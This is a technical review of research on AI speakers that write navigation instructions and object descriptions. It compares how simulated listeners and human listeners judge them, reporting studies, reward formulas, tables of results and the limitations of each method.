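The study supports a modest benefit from ensembles. Success rose by 11 points only for GPT-2, the weakest speaker, an increase of eight routes out of 75. The LSTM's 11.1-point gain was in path similarity. The Transformer's success fell by two routes, although its path similarity rose. Across the three speakers, success rose by an average of about 4.5 points, and people found two speakers' instructions slightly harder to follow when the ensemble had chosen them.

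The remaining gap to human speakers is also smaller than the paper states. The best machine speaker scored 57.3 NDTW and human speakers scored 71.0, a gap of 13.7 points. The paper gives the gap as 17.9, which is the distance to 75.2, the score of the same Transformer with a human chooser. Two other figures in the paper are consistent with a 13.7-point gap. The Transformer alone trails human speakers by 21.6 points, and the ensemble closes 36% of that, or about 7.9 points, which leaves 13.7.

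### Simulated followers and unfamiliar instructions

Model listeners that followed human instructions well chose badly among machine-written ones. Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé attribute this to covariate shift, a change in a model's inputs between training and use. The listeners had been trained only on human instructions, but the instructions they had to choose among might be ungrammatical, mention objects that weren't there, or just have a different style.

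The researchers measured the effect by giving the same instruction to a person and a simulated follower and computing the NDTW between their paths. The score doesn't depend on whether either reached the goal.

| Instructions written by | VLN-BERT | EnvDrop-CLIP | Recurrent VLN-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65.4 | 47.2 | 65.0 |
| GPT-2 | 43.1 | 31.6 | 39.9 |
| LSTM | 50.0 | 43.7 | 49.3 |
| Transformer | 52.1 | 41.5 | 51.9 |

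Agreement was lower for machine-written instructions than for human-written ones in all nine comparisons. Seven of the drops were statistically significant and ranged from 13 to 25 points. The two smaller drops, both for EnvDrop-CLIP, were not significant. A developer who tests a follower only on human instructions will therefore overestimate how well it predicts people's reactions to a machine speaker.

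Bad instructions, as well as covariate shift, could explain the drops. If the instruction is to stop at a sofa and there isn't one, every follower has to guess, and two people would also end up in different places. Only one person followed each instruction, so the study can't show how much people would have disagreed with one another. Some of the lost agreement probably comes from bad instructions and some from simulated followers' errors on unfamiliar text. Having two or more people follow each instruction would separate these causes.

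A listener's average agreement with people is also a poor guide to how well it chooses instructions. VLN-BERT and Recurrent VLN-BERT agreed with people about equally often on machine-written text, yet choosing with one VLN-BERT made the LSTM's results worse, while choosing with ten copies of Recurrent VLN-BERT made them better. EnvDrop-CLIP agreed with people least, but an ensemble of it gave the Transformer its best result. A chooser needs to rank the candidates for a single route correctly, and because it takes the highest-scoring one, it tends to pick candidates that it has overrated. Ten followers are less likely to all overrate the same instruction.

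The problem is milder here than in the shape game because these speakers offered only eleven ordinary attempts at English. Even so, using a single listener to choose among them did harm in two of three cases. *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* had warned that such scores may be poorly calibrated on ungrammatical text. That study used ensembles and also kept a fluency term in the score, as Andreas and Klein had.

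The ensembles still gained less than a human chooser could. For the Transformer, the better ensemble gained 7.9 of a possible 25.8 points. Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé conclude that listeners must either be robust to the shift or adapt to it quickly, and that developers should test them on machine-written instructions. They have released their speakers' instructions with scores for how well people followed them, the kind of data such tests require.

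### Better landmarks without a better listener

Two years earlier, in *Less is More*, Wang, Montgomery and colleagues (2021) had come close to human performance on Room-to-Room without using a listener. Machine speakers were confusing left with right and mentioning objects that didn't exist, and the paper traced these errors to the input. A machine speaker receives full 360-degree views, but people writing instructions look at less than 30% of their surroundings and mention only a few of the things they see. A model that has to work out which details matter can learn accidental associations instead.

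Their speaker, Marky-mT5, first selects landmarks and then writes about them. Its training data came from Room-across-Room, a larger collection in which people had spoken their instructions while moving along the route. The recordings show where a person was looking as they said each word. The researchers used them in four steps:

1. A parser found 971,000 phrases that name landmarks, such as "white couch".
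2. An image-text model matched each phrase to a view from the route, favouring what the speaker was looking at when they said it.
3. A detector learned from these matches to pick out landmarks on new routes, about one per photograph.
4. A language model learned to turn the pictures of the landmarks, together with simple directions such as "go hard left", into a full instruction.

In a hand-checked sample of 100 instructions, the matches from the second step had a precision of 56.5%, compared with 49.6% without the timing information. A later step adjusted each view to centre the landmark.

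People then followed instructions for 783 Room-to-Room routes in unfamiliar buildings.

| Speaker | Training data | People who reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Follower | Room-to-Room | 42.0% |
| Speaker-Follower | Room-across-Room | 57.8% |
| Marky-mT5, given only the view towards each next step | Room-across-Room | 64.9% |
| Marky-mT5, with detected landmarks | Room-across-Room | 70.8% |
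| Human writers | – | 74.9% |

The researchers credit landmarks for most of their improvement over earlier work. The new training data added 16 points, the new model with its narrower view added 7, and the detected landmarks added another 6. However, Marky-mT5's instructions were longer than those written by people (58 words versus 26) and took readers more time to follow (70 seconds per route versus 52).

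This result is compatible with the finding that speakers mainly lack a good chooser, because a speaker can avoid giving a bad instruction in two ways. It can write several and recognise the good one, or it can write a good one the first time. Marky-mT5 does the second. The three speakers in the 2023 study were trained only on Room-to-Room, and people following their instructions succeeded only 47% to 55% of the time, even with ensembles and in buildings the speakers had seen in training. The studies used different routes and different people, which can affect success rates. Speaker-Follower's instructions for the same routes led to 36% success in one study and 42% in another. But Marky-mT5's lead of 16 points or more is hard to attribute to these differences alone, so better data and grounding probably helped people more than a better listener did.

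On the longer routes of Room-across-Room, Marky-mT5 fell well short of human performance. Wang, Montgomery and colleagues also gave these instructions to a simulated follower, which allows a direct comparison. The follower's results combine instructions in English, Hindi and Telugu.

| Instructions | Simulated follower's success | People's success |
|---|---|---|
| Marky-mT5, next-step views only | 53.6% | 53.3% |
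| Marky-mT5, detected landmarks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Marky-mT5, landmarks taken from human instructions | 56.4% | 63.3% |
| Human writers | 56.5% | 78.4% |

The follower ranked the four sets of instructions in the same order as people did, but its scores for them were almost the same. People scored 17 points higher with human instructions than with Marky-mT5's, while the follower scored less than one point higher. The follower trailed people by a listener gap of 22 points on human text but only 6 on machine text. It failed on more than 40% of routes even with good instructions, so it may have been unable to use what made the human ones better. A developer who relied on the follower's scores would have concluded that Marky-mT5 had reached human level.

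The simulated follower was more useful for comparing two versions of the same system. When detected landmarks replaced those taken from human instructions, its success rate fell by 0.7 points and people's fell by 1.8. CIDEr fell from 31.7 to 7.5 because the instructions mentioned different but equally usable landmarks.

A listener model should be able to catch one of Marky-mT5's remaining faults. The language model receives only the chosen landmarks and not their surroundings, so it may write "Leave the room" for a room with several exits. A follower that tried the instruction would sometimes take the wrong door, and a speaker could then rank another candidate higher. The study did not combine Marky-mT5 with a listener model.

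### Recent systems and their human tests

Newer systems match human writers when a simulated follower is used to score the instructions. *VTInstructor* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) draws the path, the turns and the goal onto frames of first-person video to help a vision-language model describe a route. A simulated follower reached the goal 63.3% of the time with the model's instructions and 61.6% with human ones. With instructions from general-purpose commercial models, its success rate ranged from 21.7% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 48.6% (Qwen3.5-Plus).

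Yang and colleagues caution that a single follower can't show that a model writes better instructions than people. Given the Marky-mT5 results, even a claim of parity needs to be checked with people, though these are the shorter Room-to-Room routes, on which Marky-mT5 was only 4 points behind human writers. The low scores of the commercial models are also hard to interpret. With Claude Opus 4.6's instructions, the follower came within three metres of the goal on 49% of routes but stopped there on only 22%. The instructions may have described the stopping point badly, or the follower may have handled their style poorly because it hadn't been trained on it. *VTInstructor* was trained on the dataset's human instructions, with a reward for similar wording, while the commercial models were given only a few examples in their prompts.

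The human test in that study used 50 video tours of real buildings. Three people rated the instructions, but nobody had to follow them to find the way. On whether a newcomer could reproduce the route, *VTInstructor* averaged 4.35 out of 5, against 2.29 for GPT-5.4. The raters also had frames from the route in front of them, so they could easily spot a wrong turn but would have trouble noticing an ambiguity that would confuse someone who hasn't seen the route. *GoViG* (2025) has a similar design, with two simulated followers and 21 people who scored the instructions. *Goal-oriented Navigation Instruction Generation with Tour Video Priors* (2026) relies on text similarity, a multiple-choice test and an off-the-shelf follower.

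*GROKE* (2026) goes further and proposes a language-model agent as a standard judge of street directions. Its test sets at least have a human baseline. People following the same human-written directions in Street View had succeeded 86% and 84% of the time.

A simulated follower can also supply the reward for training. Zhao, Wang and Li (2025), in *LaF-GRPO*, train a speaker to guide blind pedestrians, one step at a time, through a simulated town. A language model without vision plays the pedestrian and turns each instruction into a direction, a distance and a yes-or-no answer on whether it contains a hazard warning. The reward compares these with the actions that a reference instruction would produce:

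R = 0.4 × [same direction] + 0.4 × [same distance] + 0.2 × [same warning]

Each bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The rest of the training signal consists of rewards for format and for similarity to the reference text. Adding the follower's reward raised navigational accuracy from 67.3% to 68.1%, and GPT-4o preferred the resulting instructions in 58.3% of comparisons. No blind people tested the instructions. The simulated pedestrian would react to "two small steps" based on its training examples, and the experiment does not show that those examples reflect how blind people walk.

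Tests in which people walk real routes have used small samples. *LLM-Guided Agentic Floor Plan Parsing for Accessible Indoor Navigation* (2026) reports a test in which one sighted evaluator followed spoken instructions along 39 routes in a university building. Success required reaching the destination without leaving the route or meeting a hazard. The success rate was 92% on short routes, 77% on medium ones and 62% on long ones. On a larger and more complex floor, the rates were 77%, 62% and 38%. With 13 routes in each group, one failure changes a rate by nearly 8 percentage points. The system is meant for blind and low-vision people, who might do better or worse than a sighted walker.

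In *Navig-AI-tion* (2026), 12 people walked outdoors using AI-written instructions alone, AI-written instructions with spatial audio, or Google Maps. They strayed more than ten metres from the route least often when they had the audio. On one route, the AI instructions alone led to more of these detours than Google Maps did, though the reported statistics imply that this comparison included only three people. Neither study also tested its instructions on a simulated follower, so the two studies do not measure the listener gap on real streets and corridors.

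## Referring expressions trained on predicted human gaze and on people's responses

A reward based on success is the same for a three-word description and a thirty-word one if both lead the listener to the target. But a person needs more time and attention to understand the longer one. Some researchers have therefore trained model listeners on records of how people understand descriptions, and others have based the reward on people's own responses. Much of this work uses referring expressions, which are phrases such as "the cup on the left" that pick out one object in a scene.

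### Length and specificity in machine descriptions

Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, collected written and spoken human descriptions of objects in 1,485 photographs and had eight models describe the same objects. Other people then read each description and clicked on the object they thought it described. These readers chose the right object for 89% of the written human descriptions and 92% of the spoken ones, but for only 60% of the descriptions by GPT-4o, the most successful model.

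GPT-4o's main problem was ambiguity. People identified the right object from 83% of its descriptions when the photograph contained only one object of that kind, but from 48% when it contained several. For one photograph of several cookies, GPT-4o described the chocolate flavour, the crackled surface and the chequered cloth, which did not single out the target, whereas a person wrote "the largest cookie". GPT-4o's descriptions were also long. Even in those that identified the object, about 90% of the words didn't help people find it, compared with less than 10% in human descriptions. Telling GPT-4o to be brief cut that share to 53%, but people's success rate fell to 52%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

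In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) separate a description's length from its specificity, meaning how well it singles out its picture. They had CLIP rank 5,000 photographs by how well each matched a caption. With human captions, the right photograph ranked 27th on average. Padding the captions with empty phrases lowered it to 34th, while adding real details raised it to 12th. Thirty people generally preferred detailed captions to padded ones of similar length.

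When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to be as concise as possible, its captions became slightly more specific, which seems to conflict with GPT-4o's drop in success. The distractors may explain the difference. Naming the main objects usually separates a photograph from 4,999 others, so a short caption can still be specific. But when a description has to pick out one of several cookies in a photograph, dropping the word "largest" can make it useless. The measures also differ, since CLIP judged the captions and people judged the referring expressions. A strict limit of 200 characters worked less well than the request for conciseness, with the right photograph ranking about ten places lower, so it matters which words a speaker drops as well as how many.

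Model listeners do not reliably detect these faults. Ma and colleagues gave the same descriptions to CogVLM-Grounding, a model trained to locate objects. It found only 64% of the objects from human descriptions, and agreed with people on whether a GPT-4o description worked 62% of the time. Apart from one very weak speaker's descriptions, it outperformed people only on its own (33% against 27%), much as GPT-4o did in the flag game. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners* (Junker, Ali and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models also struggled with colour descriptions whose meaning depends on the other colours in view.

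### Predicting where a listener looks

In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) use eye movements to estimate which words help listeners. Their data come from an earlier experiment in which people listened to a description of an object in a photograph while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The recordings include the time of each word and each fixation (a point where the eyes rest). They pair each word with the last fixation before the next word began, after allowing 200 milliseconds for hearing. Some short words had no fixation of their own.

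The researchers trained Molmo-7B-D, a vision-language model that can point at objects, on 16,982 gaze recordings for 1,799 photograph–description pairs. The model learned to predict the next fixation from the photograph, the words so far and the earlier fixations. On new descriptions, its predicted path ended on the target 84.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% for ART, an earlier gaze model. However, ART's predictions were nearer to the closest human recording at each of the first five words, which matters because some of the rewards depend on single words.

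The researchers then froze this gaze listener and trained another copy of Molmo as the speaker. The speaker received a photograph with a red box around the target and wrote a description, and the gaze listener predicted a path of fixations from that description. A KL penalty kept the speaker close to the original Molmo. A version trained without the penalty eventually reached a higher reward, but its descriptions shrank to one or two tokens and worked less well.

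### Four rewards from one path

Let gₜ be the predicted fixation for word t, g₀ the starting point, b the box around the target and d(g, b) the distance from a fixation to the box. Wright and Suhr tried four ways of giving word t a reward rₜ:

- **Last-point hit:** rₜ = 1 for every word if the last fixation is inside b, and 0 otherwise.
- **Any hit:** rₜ = 1 for every word if at least one fixation is inside b, and 0 otherwise.
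- **Before first hit:** rₜ = 1 for each word up to and including the first one whose fixation is inside b, and 0 for later words. The marker that ends the description also gets 1 if there was a hit.
- **Shaping:** rₜ = [d(gₜ₋₁, b) − d(gₜ, b)] / d(g₀, b), the share of the original distance that the word removes.

In an invented example, the listener's gaze starts 200 pixels from a man in a pink shirt, and the speaker writes "man in pink shirt". The distance is 120 pixels after "man" and after "in", then zero after "pink" and after "shirt". The two hit rewards give every word 1. The before-first-hit reward gives 1 to "man", "in" and "pink" but 0 to "shirt". The shaping reward gives the four words 0.4, 0, 0.6 and 0.

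The shaping rewards always add up to

r₁ + … + r_T = 1 − d(g_T, b) / d(g₀, b)

where T is the number of words. A description that ends on the target therefore earns a total of 1 whatever its length, and a word that moves the gaze away earns a negative reward. Before first hit also discourages surplus words, because the training method rescales each batch of rewards to run from −1 to 1, which turns a reward of 0 into −1. The any-hit reward has no such brake, and a longer description gives the gaze more chances to land on the target.

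The researchers also trained four speakers with an ordinary model listener, the original Molmo, which points at the object that a description seems to refer to. One speaker was rewarded when the listener pointed correctly after the whole description. For the other three, the listener pointed after every word, and the any-hit, before-first-hit and shaping rewards counted those points as fixations.

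### Results with human listeners

The human test used 200 examples from each of four test sets. A synthetic voice read each description aloud, and three people clicked on the object they thought it described. The table also shows the success of Qwen2.5-VL on the full test sets. This vision-language model, from a different family, was a held-out listener.

| Speaker | People | Qwen | Words | Seconds to find target |
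|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Molmo | 75.2% | 45.7% | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| Gaze, last-point hit | 77.7% | 54.3% | 11.0 | 8.3 |
| Gaze, any hit | 80.0% | 51.8% | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Gaze, before first hit | 73.3% | 54.2% | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Gaze, shaping | 75.5% | 51.4% | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Ordinary listener, success | 86.0% | 61.9% | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| Ordinary listener, any hit | 85.0% | 58.0% | 24.4 | 11.3 |
| Ordinary listener, before first hit | 66.8% | 46.2% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
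| Ordinary listener, shaping | 73.9% | 52.1% | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Human writers | 92.5% | 89.0% | 3.4 | 3.9 |

The abstract reports that length fell from 15.4 to 4.0 words and success rose from 75.2% to 80.0%, but these results come from different speakers. The shaping speaker produced the 4.0-word descriptions, which people understood about as often as the original model's. The any-hit speaker reached 80.0% success with 9.5-word descriptions. Its 4.8-point gain is a little over two standard errors if each figure is based on 800 independent descriptions.

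The any-hit speaker gained most on RefCOCO objects other than people, where success rose from 65.5% to 77.3%. On photographs containing several objects of the target's kind, success rose only from 62.8% to 65.8%, while human descriptions reached 84.8%. The shaping speaker's word choice was closest to people's. It was the only machine speaker to rely mostly on position, once describing a bowl only as "Bottom-left".

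Training with the ordinary listener raised accuracy the most. The speaker rewarded for success reached 86.0% with people, nearly 11 points above the original model, but its descriptions were five times as long as human ones. The any-hit speaker's descriptions were seven times as long as human ones, and people needed more than 11 seconds to find the target. People clicked before the voice had finished in 45% of trials with the any-hit speaker and 41% with the success-trained speaker, so much of the extra text came after they had guessed. With human descriptions, they clicked early in 5% of trials.

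Which speaker is better depends on how much a listener's time counts. Wright and Suhr combine accuracy A and length L in a distance from human performance:

distance = √(a² + l²), with a = (A_human − A) / (A_human − A_Molmo) and l = (L − L_human) / (L_Molmo − L_human)

A speaker that does better than human writers on either measure gets zero for that part of the score. The original Molmo scores √2, or 1.41, and human writers score 0. The gaze speaker with the any-hit reward has the best machine score, 0.88, while the speaker trained on the ordinary listener's success scores 1.29. The formula gives 12 surplus words the same weight as the gap of 17.3 percentage points in accuracy. The success-trained speaker is the better choice if finding the right object matters more than saving a few seconds of listening.

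### What the gaze recordings add

Brevity seems to come mainly from the word-by-word rewards. Descriptions were also about four words long when the ordinary listener supplied the shaping reward, and even shorter with the before-first-hit reward. But when the researchers trained a gaze listener to predict only the final fixation and rewarded success, the descriptions averaged 21 words. Using gaze data with the before-first-hit reward did raise people's success by 6.5 points over the ordinary listener, though the descriptions were also twice as long.

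A length penalty may work about as well as training on predicted gaze. The researchers retrained the speaker that had been trained on the ordinary listener's success, this time subtracting 0.05 from the reward for each token. Its success with Qwen barely changed, at 61.1%, while its average length fell from 19.7 to 9.5 words on the full test sets. The gaze speaker with the any-hit reward reached only 51.8%, with an average of 8.9 words. On the combined distance, measured with Qwen, the penalised speaker scored 0.83 and the best gaze speaker 0.81. The researchers did not test the penalised speaker on people, so it is unclear whether training on gaze helps human listeners in any way that a length penalty doesn't.

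Imitating people worked even better, as measured with Qwen. Fine-tuning Molmo on about 90 human-written descriptions gave a success rate of 60.3%, an average length of 3.3 words and a combined distance of 0.71. Then adding gaze rewards made the results worse. Training the gaze listener required thousands of recordings of people hearing human-written descriptions, so the method saves little where suitable examples already exist. It might be more useful if a gaze listener trained on one kind of description could guide speakers in a task that has no examples, but this study doesn't test that.

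The gains also depended on the speaker model. With the same settings, the gaze shaping reward lowered Qwen's success from 28.3% to 20.5% with expressions from LLaVA-1.5 and from 31.8% to 29.4% with those from PaliGemma. The researchers attribute the drops to not tuning the settings for each model, especially the KL penalty.

### Where Qwen and people disagreed

Across the nine machine speakers, Qwen's success correlates with people's at about 0.81, as calculated from the table, and the same two speakers ranked highest with both listeners. Qwen was less reliable at showing whether a particular change helped. It did 8.5 points better with the gaze speaker trained on the "before first hit" reward than with the original Molmo, while people did 1.9 points worse. This is probably because the reward counts a passing glance. Once the predicted gaze had reached the target, it stayed there only 37%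 of the time, the lowest rate for any trained speaker.

Qwen also did better with the speaker trained using the ordinary listener and shaping than with the original, whereas people did slightly worse. More than half of that speaker's descriptions contained double spaces, and some had spaces inside words. Wright and Suhr suspect that the extra tokens gave the listener more chances to find the target without adding meaning. The spaces inside words also garbled the synthetic speech, so people might have done better reading the text. With the before-first-hit reward, the speaker trained using the ordinary listener occasionally wrote only coordinates, which Molmo can interpret but people can't.

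Qwen trailed people by 3.5 points on human descriptions, but by 19 to 30 points on machine-generated ones. Qwen's task was somewhat harder, because it had to draw a box around the object while people only clicked inside the target's box, but this was true for both kinds of description. A developer relying on Qwen would conclude that human descriptions beat the original Molmo's by 43 points, when the advantage with human listeners was 17. The simulated follower in the Marky-mT5 study erred in the opposite direction, missing most of the advantage of human instructions.

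The gaze recordings are in English and include only trials in which the person found the target, so the listener has no examples of what people do when a description confuses them. That may help explain why the shaping speaker produced more ambiguous descriptions in a sample of 50 that one of the researchers checked. In the same check, the average number of unnecessary words fell from 13.4 for the original Molmo to 3.3 for the shaping speaker. The gaze reward made descriptions much shorter, but it didn't clearly reduce the proportion of unnecessary words, which was roughly four in five for both speakers based on the average lengths in the table.

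### Learning from how people carry out instructions

Another approach, taken by Kojima, Suhr and Artzi (2021) in *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior*, is to use people as the listeners during training. They used CerealBar, a computer game in which a leader and a follower collect sets of cards. The machine leader sees the whole landscape, plans which cards to take and writes instructions for a human follower, who sees only what lies ahead and tries to carry them out.

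After each instruction, the game showed the follower the path they had taken and asked whether they had been able to follow the instruction correctly and whether it was grammatical. The researchers turned the answers and the path into training examples:

1. If either answer was no, the instruction became a bad example for the leader's plan.
2. If both answers were yes, it became a good example for the path the person had actually taken.
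3. If that path also carried out the plan, the instruction became a good example for the plan too.

The second rule makes use of misunderstandings. Suppose the leader's plan is for the follower to collect a green card, but the follower reads the instruction, goes to a red one and considers it correct. The instruction failed to convey the plan, but it is probably a good way to send someone to the red card.

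Bad examples need careful handling, because the training loss can fall without limit as the model makes a bad instruction less and less likely. The researchers therefore multiplied each bad example by

weight = P(instruction now) / P(instruction when the model wrote it)

The weight shrinks as the model abandons the instruction. Without it, the system became largely unusable.

The leader began with 7,147 examples from games between people. It then went through 14 rounds of play and retraining, with about 100 games per round. In total, people played 1,445 games and received 27,031 instructions, at a cost of $2,895. The share of instructions that people completed as planned rose from 44.7% to 79.3%. To check whether people had just improved at the game, the researchers brought back the original leader in the last round, and people completed 45.1% of its instructions. In a separate seven-round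 comparison, a version that used only people's actions, and not their answers to the two questions, had a similar completion rate.

People's success improved, but the instructions became shorter and used fewer different words, partly because the leader dropped mistaken phrases. It also left out landmarks that people needed. The share of faulty instructions fell from 68.5% to 26.8%. The share of faulty instructions that left out necessary information rose from 8% to 26%, which implies a small increase across all instructions, from about 5% to 7%. Kojima and colleagues suggest that people may have made up for missing details by exploring until they found the card. Finding the card this way still earns the reward, so the reward can fail to reflect a listener's effort even when the listener is a person.

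### Learning from games with people

Gul and Artzi (2024), in *COGEN*, trained one model to play both roles in a reference game with people. Each game showed ten similar tangrams, and the only feedback was whether the listener had chosen the right one. The model received a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. After each round, the researchers retrained the model on all the games so far.

A speaker that learns only from its own messages is never trained on alternatives, so its language can drift away from ordinary usage even while people understand it better. Gul and Artzi countered this by also training the speaker on people's descriptions from games in which the model, as listener, picked the right tangram. The model's own successful descriptions became training examples for the listener. The speaker also sampled several descriptions and used the model's listening ability to rerank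 them.

The study ran for four rounds. Each system played 2,000 games in each role in the first round, and the number rose by 500 in every later round. The systems cost $12,980 in total. People's success with the full system's descriptions rose from 52.0% to 78.1%. A version without shared examples or reranking reached about 61%. The full system also used a larger vocabulary and language closer to that of human players.

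People still did better than the model. The paper reports that the models started at least 33 points below human pairs, which would put human success at about 86%. Human listeners supplied both a reward and new descriptions in this system, so the result doesn't show what the reward alone can achieve. The weaker version's gain of about 12.5 points over the four rounds gives some indication.

Rewards from people cost more than rewards from a model, but a single training run can be affordable. The CerealBar study paid about 11 cents per instruction. At that price, having people respond to the 64,000 descriptions in one of Wright and Suhr's training runs would cost roughly $7,000. They trained eight designs three times each, which would bring the total to about $165,000. A model listener makes it much easier to compare designs, and people could then help train the most promising one.

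### Rewarding success and brevity together

Tang, Mao and Suhr (2024), in *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication*, also trained a speaker on whether listeners found its target. The speaker and listener viewed the same scene from different positions, so a phrase like "on the left" could be true for one and false for the other. The listener's success is evidence of whether the speaker took the listener's position into account, but again it doesn't measure the listener's effort.

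Vaduguru and colleagues tested the effect of including message length in the speaker's reward. In their repeated games, the speaker rewarded only for success achieved higher accuracy with people than the one rewarded for both success and brevity, but its messages were much longer and grew by another 7% during a game. Rewarding brevity alone made messages shorter but harder to understand. With both rewards, a speaker can't gain by leaving out a word that its model listener needs, but a human listener may still need words that the model doesn't.

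Word count is only a rough measure of a listener's effort. In Wright and Suhr's experiment, people took about 4.0 seconds to find the target from the shortest machine descriptions, which averaged 2.0 words. With human descriptions, which averaged 3.4 words, they took 3.9 seconds and found the target much more often.

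## Adapting to one particular listener

Even a reward based on many people's responses measures only what they understand on average, which can be a poor guide to what any one of them understands. Suppose a speaker has to tell a listener which building to meet at. The listener is either someone who grew up in the town and moved away or a tourist who arrived yesterday. The figures in this invented example are the probabilities that each listener goes to the right building.

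| Description | Former resident | Tourist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the old post office" | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| "the Blue Café" (opened last month) | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| "the brick building near the square" | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A speaker that maximises average success across listeners picks the vague description, although a much better one exists for each listener. Its model of the average listener is already accurate here, so improving that model wouldn't help, and the speaker has to know who is listening.

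### Listeners who read between the lines

People differ in vocabulary and knowledge, and also in how much they infer from what a speaker leaves out. Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, simulated this last difference with coloured shapes. Suppose a game contains a red circle, a red square and a blue circle, and the speaker says "red". A literal listener can only guess between the two red shapes. A pragmatic listener reasons that a speaker who meant the red square would have said "square", and picks the red circle. In the notation of the Rational Speech Acts model, this listener works backwards from the speaker:

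L(t|u) ∝ S(u|t) × P(t)

The researchers paired each kind of listener with a plain speaker, designed for a literal listener, and a terse speaker, designed for a pragmatic one. A message could name the target's colour, its shape or both, and each word carried a penalty. The table shows how often the listener found the target among five pictures.

| Listener | Plain speaker | Terse speaker |
|---|---|---|
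| Literal | 85.5% | 80.5% |
| Pragmatic | 85.6% | 81.2% |

Naszádi and colleagues had expected matched pairs to do best. Pragmatic reasoning helped with the terse speaker, but by less than a point, while both listeners did 4 to 5 points better with the plain speaker. The plain speaker averaged 1.24 words per message and the terse one 1.09, so most of the improvement came from adding a second word to roughly 15% more of the messages. The listeners had learned the words imperfectly, and a second word gave them another chance to understand the message. Listeners also learned the language better from the plain speaker, whether or not they reasoned pragmatically.

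Being explicit is therefore a sensible default when a speaker doesn't know how much a listener will infer. It takes the listener some extra time, though, and it doesn't help someone who doesn't know the words.

### Inferring what a listener understands

Zhu, Neubig and Bisk (2021), in *Few-shot Language Coordination by Modeling Theory of Mind*, had a speaker work out a listener's vocabulary from a few exchanges. They translated captions of photographs from English into nine other languages and trained 120 simulated listeners. Each listener knew 5,000 words, divided at random among the ten languages, so one might know mostly Greek and another a mixture of German and Japanese. The speaker met a new listener for a session of 20 games with ten similar photographs each. In every game it did the following:

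1. It wrote five captions of the target in each language, 50 in all.
2. It updated its model of the listener with a few small training steps on the listener's earlier choices.
3. It used the updated model to predict how likely the listener was to pick the target after each caption, and sent the best one.

A handful of choices is normally too little data to train a network. The researchers therefore used meta-learning to find starting weights from which a few updates are enough to fit a new listener. During training, they updated the listener model on part of a simulated listener's history, measured how well it predicted that listener's other choices, and adjusted the starting weights to improve the prediction. They repeated this with 80 of the listeners and kept 20 for the final test.

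| How the speaker chose among its captions | Listener's success |
|---|---|
| Its own probabilities | 37.4% |
| A fixed listener | 42.8% |
| A model adapted to this listener | 58.2% |
| The listener itself | 91.2% |

The last row shows the upper limit, because there the speaker could test every caption on the actual listener before sending one. Adapting gained 15 points over the fixed listener, about a third of the possible gain. That figure is an average over whole sessions, including the first games, when the speaker had no information about its partner. The model's predictions of the listener's choices became significantly more accurate within a session, so the speaker was learning about the individual.

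Zhu and colleagues also tried the method on household tasks in a simulated home, with 50 simulated listeners that understood different levels of detail. If a listener took the wine bottle to the microwave when asked to cool it, the speaker could switch to "walk to the fridge". Here the score included a cost for detailed instructions:

score(u) = P(right action | u, listener's history) × exp(−κ × cost(u))

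With κ at 0, the speaker spelled out nearly every action. With κ at 10, it mostly named the whole task and did no better than a speaker that chose the level of detail at random. At low values of κ, it earned more points than the random speaker at lower cost.

No people took part in either experiment. The method could be used with people, because it only needs to observe what a listener does. But its starting weights come from a population that the researchers designed, and the test listeners came from that same population. The method might need far more than 20 games to learn about someone who misunderstands captions for a reason that no simulated listener shared.

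### Steering the speaker during generation

Choosing among finished captions works only if one of them suits the listener. In *Speaking the Language of Your Listener*, Takmaz, Brandizzi and colleagues (2023) changed the caption while the speaker was producing it. They trained the speaker on conversations about photographs of appliances, food, indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and vehicles, and each simulated listener on only one of these five subjects. Given human descriptions, a listener picked the right photograph from a set of six 83% of the time for its own subject and 19% for the others, barely better than guessing.

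The speaker had a simulator, a small network trained to predict which photograph a given type of listener would pick. The speaker drafted a description and sent it if the simulator predicted the right choice. Otherwise, the program computed how far the prediction was from the target, traced the error back to the speaker's initial hidden state (the list of numbers from which it starts a sentence), and adjusted those numbers. The speaker then wrote a new draft, repeating the process up to a set limit. The speaker's weights never changed, so it could return to its ordinary language for the next listener.

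| Simulator | Subject the listener knows | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 19.1% |
| Trained on a general listener | 65.1% | 19.1% |
| Trained on this type of listener | 71.8% | 26.7% |

The general simulator clearly shows how modeling an average listener can fail an individual one. It raised success by 13 points when the listener knew the subject, but it didn't help when the subject was unfamiliar. The specific simulator helped in both cases, though the listener still chose wrongly nearly three-quarters of the time on unfamiliar subjects. The researchers also chose which simulator the speaker used, so the speaker didn't have to work out what kind of listener it had.

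Some of the adapted descriptions would be of little use to a person. For a photograph of a salad, with a listener trained only on indoor scenes, the speaker model produced "must bookshelves in the salad?" For a pink food truck, with a listener trained only on food, it produced "pink donuts". A person might find the truck from the word "pink", but the mention of bookshelves would probably mislead them. Takmaz and colleagues, who used only simulated listeners, warn that people may not understand such text even when artificial listeners do, and suggest rewarding fluency or adding human feedback.

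### Text for one listener and not another

In *Know your audience* (Singh, Ding and colleagues, 2022), the researchers took specialisation to an extreme. Their game is based on Dixit, a party game in which a clue earns points if some players understand it and others don't. The speaker's reward was

R = [listener A is right] − [listener B is right]

where each bracket is 1 or 0. Both listeners were copies of one frozen image-text model, but B saw altered pictures. The speaker was a captioner in which only a small connecting layer could change. Nobody told it how the listeners differed.

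The speaker learned from the reward how B's vision was limited. When B saw only the top right corner of each picture, the speaker described objects elsewhere in the picture. When B's pictures were blurred, it named objects but avoided colours, even though colours remain visible through a blur. When B saw in greyscale, the speaker ended up using only colour words. On real photographs, its captions changed from ones such as "person in front of a bicycle" to ones such as "red and white".

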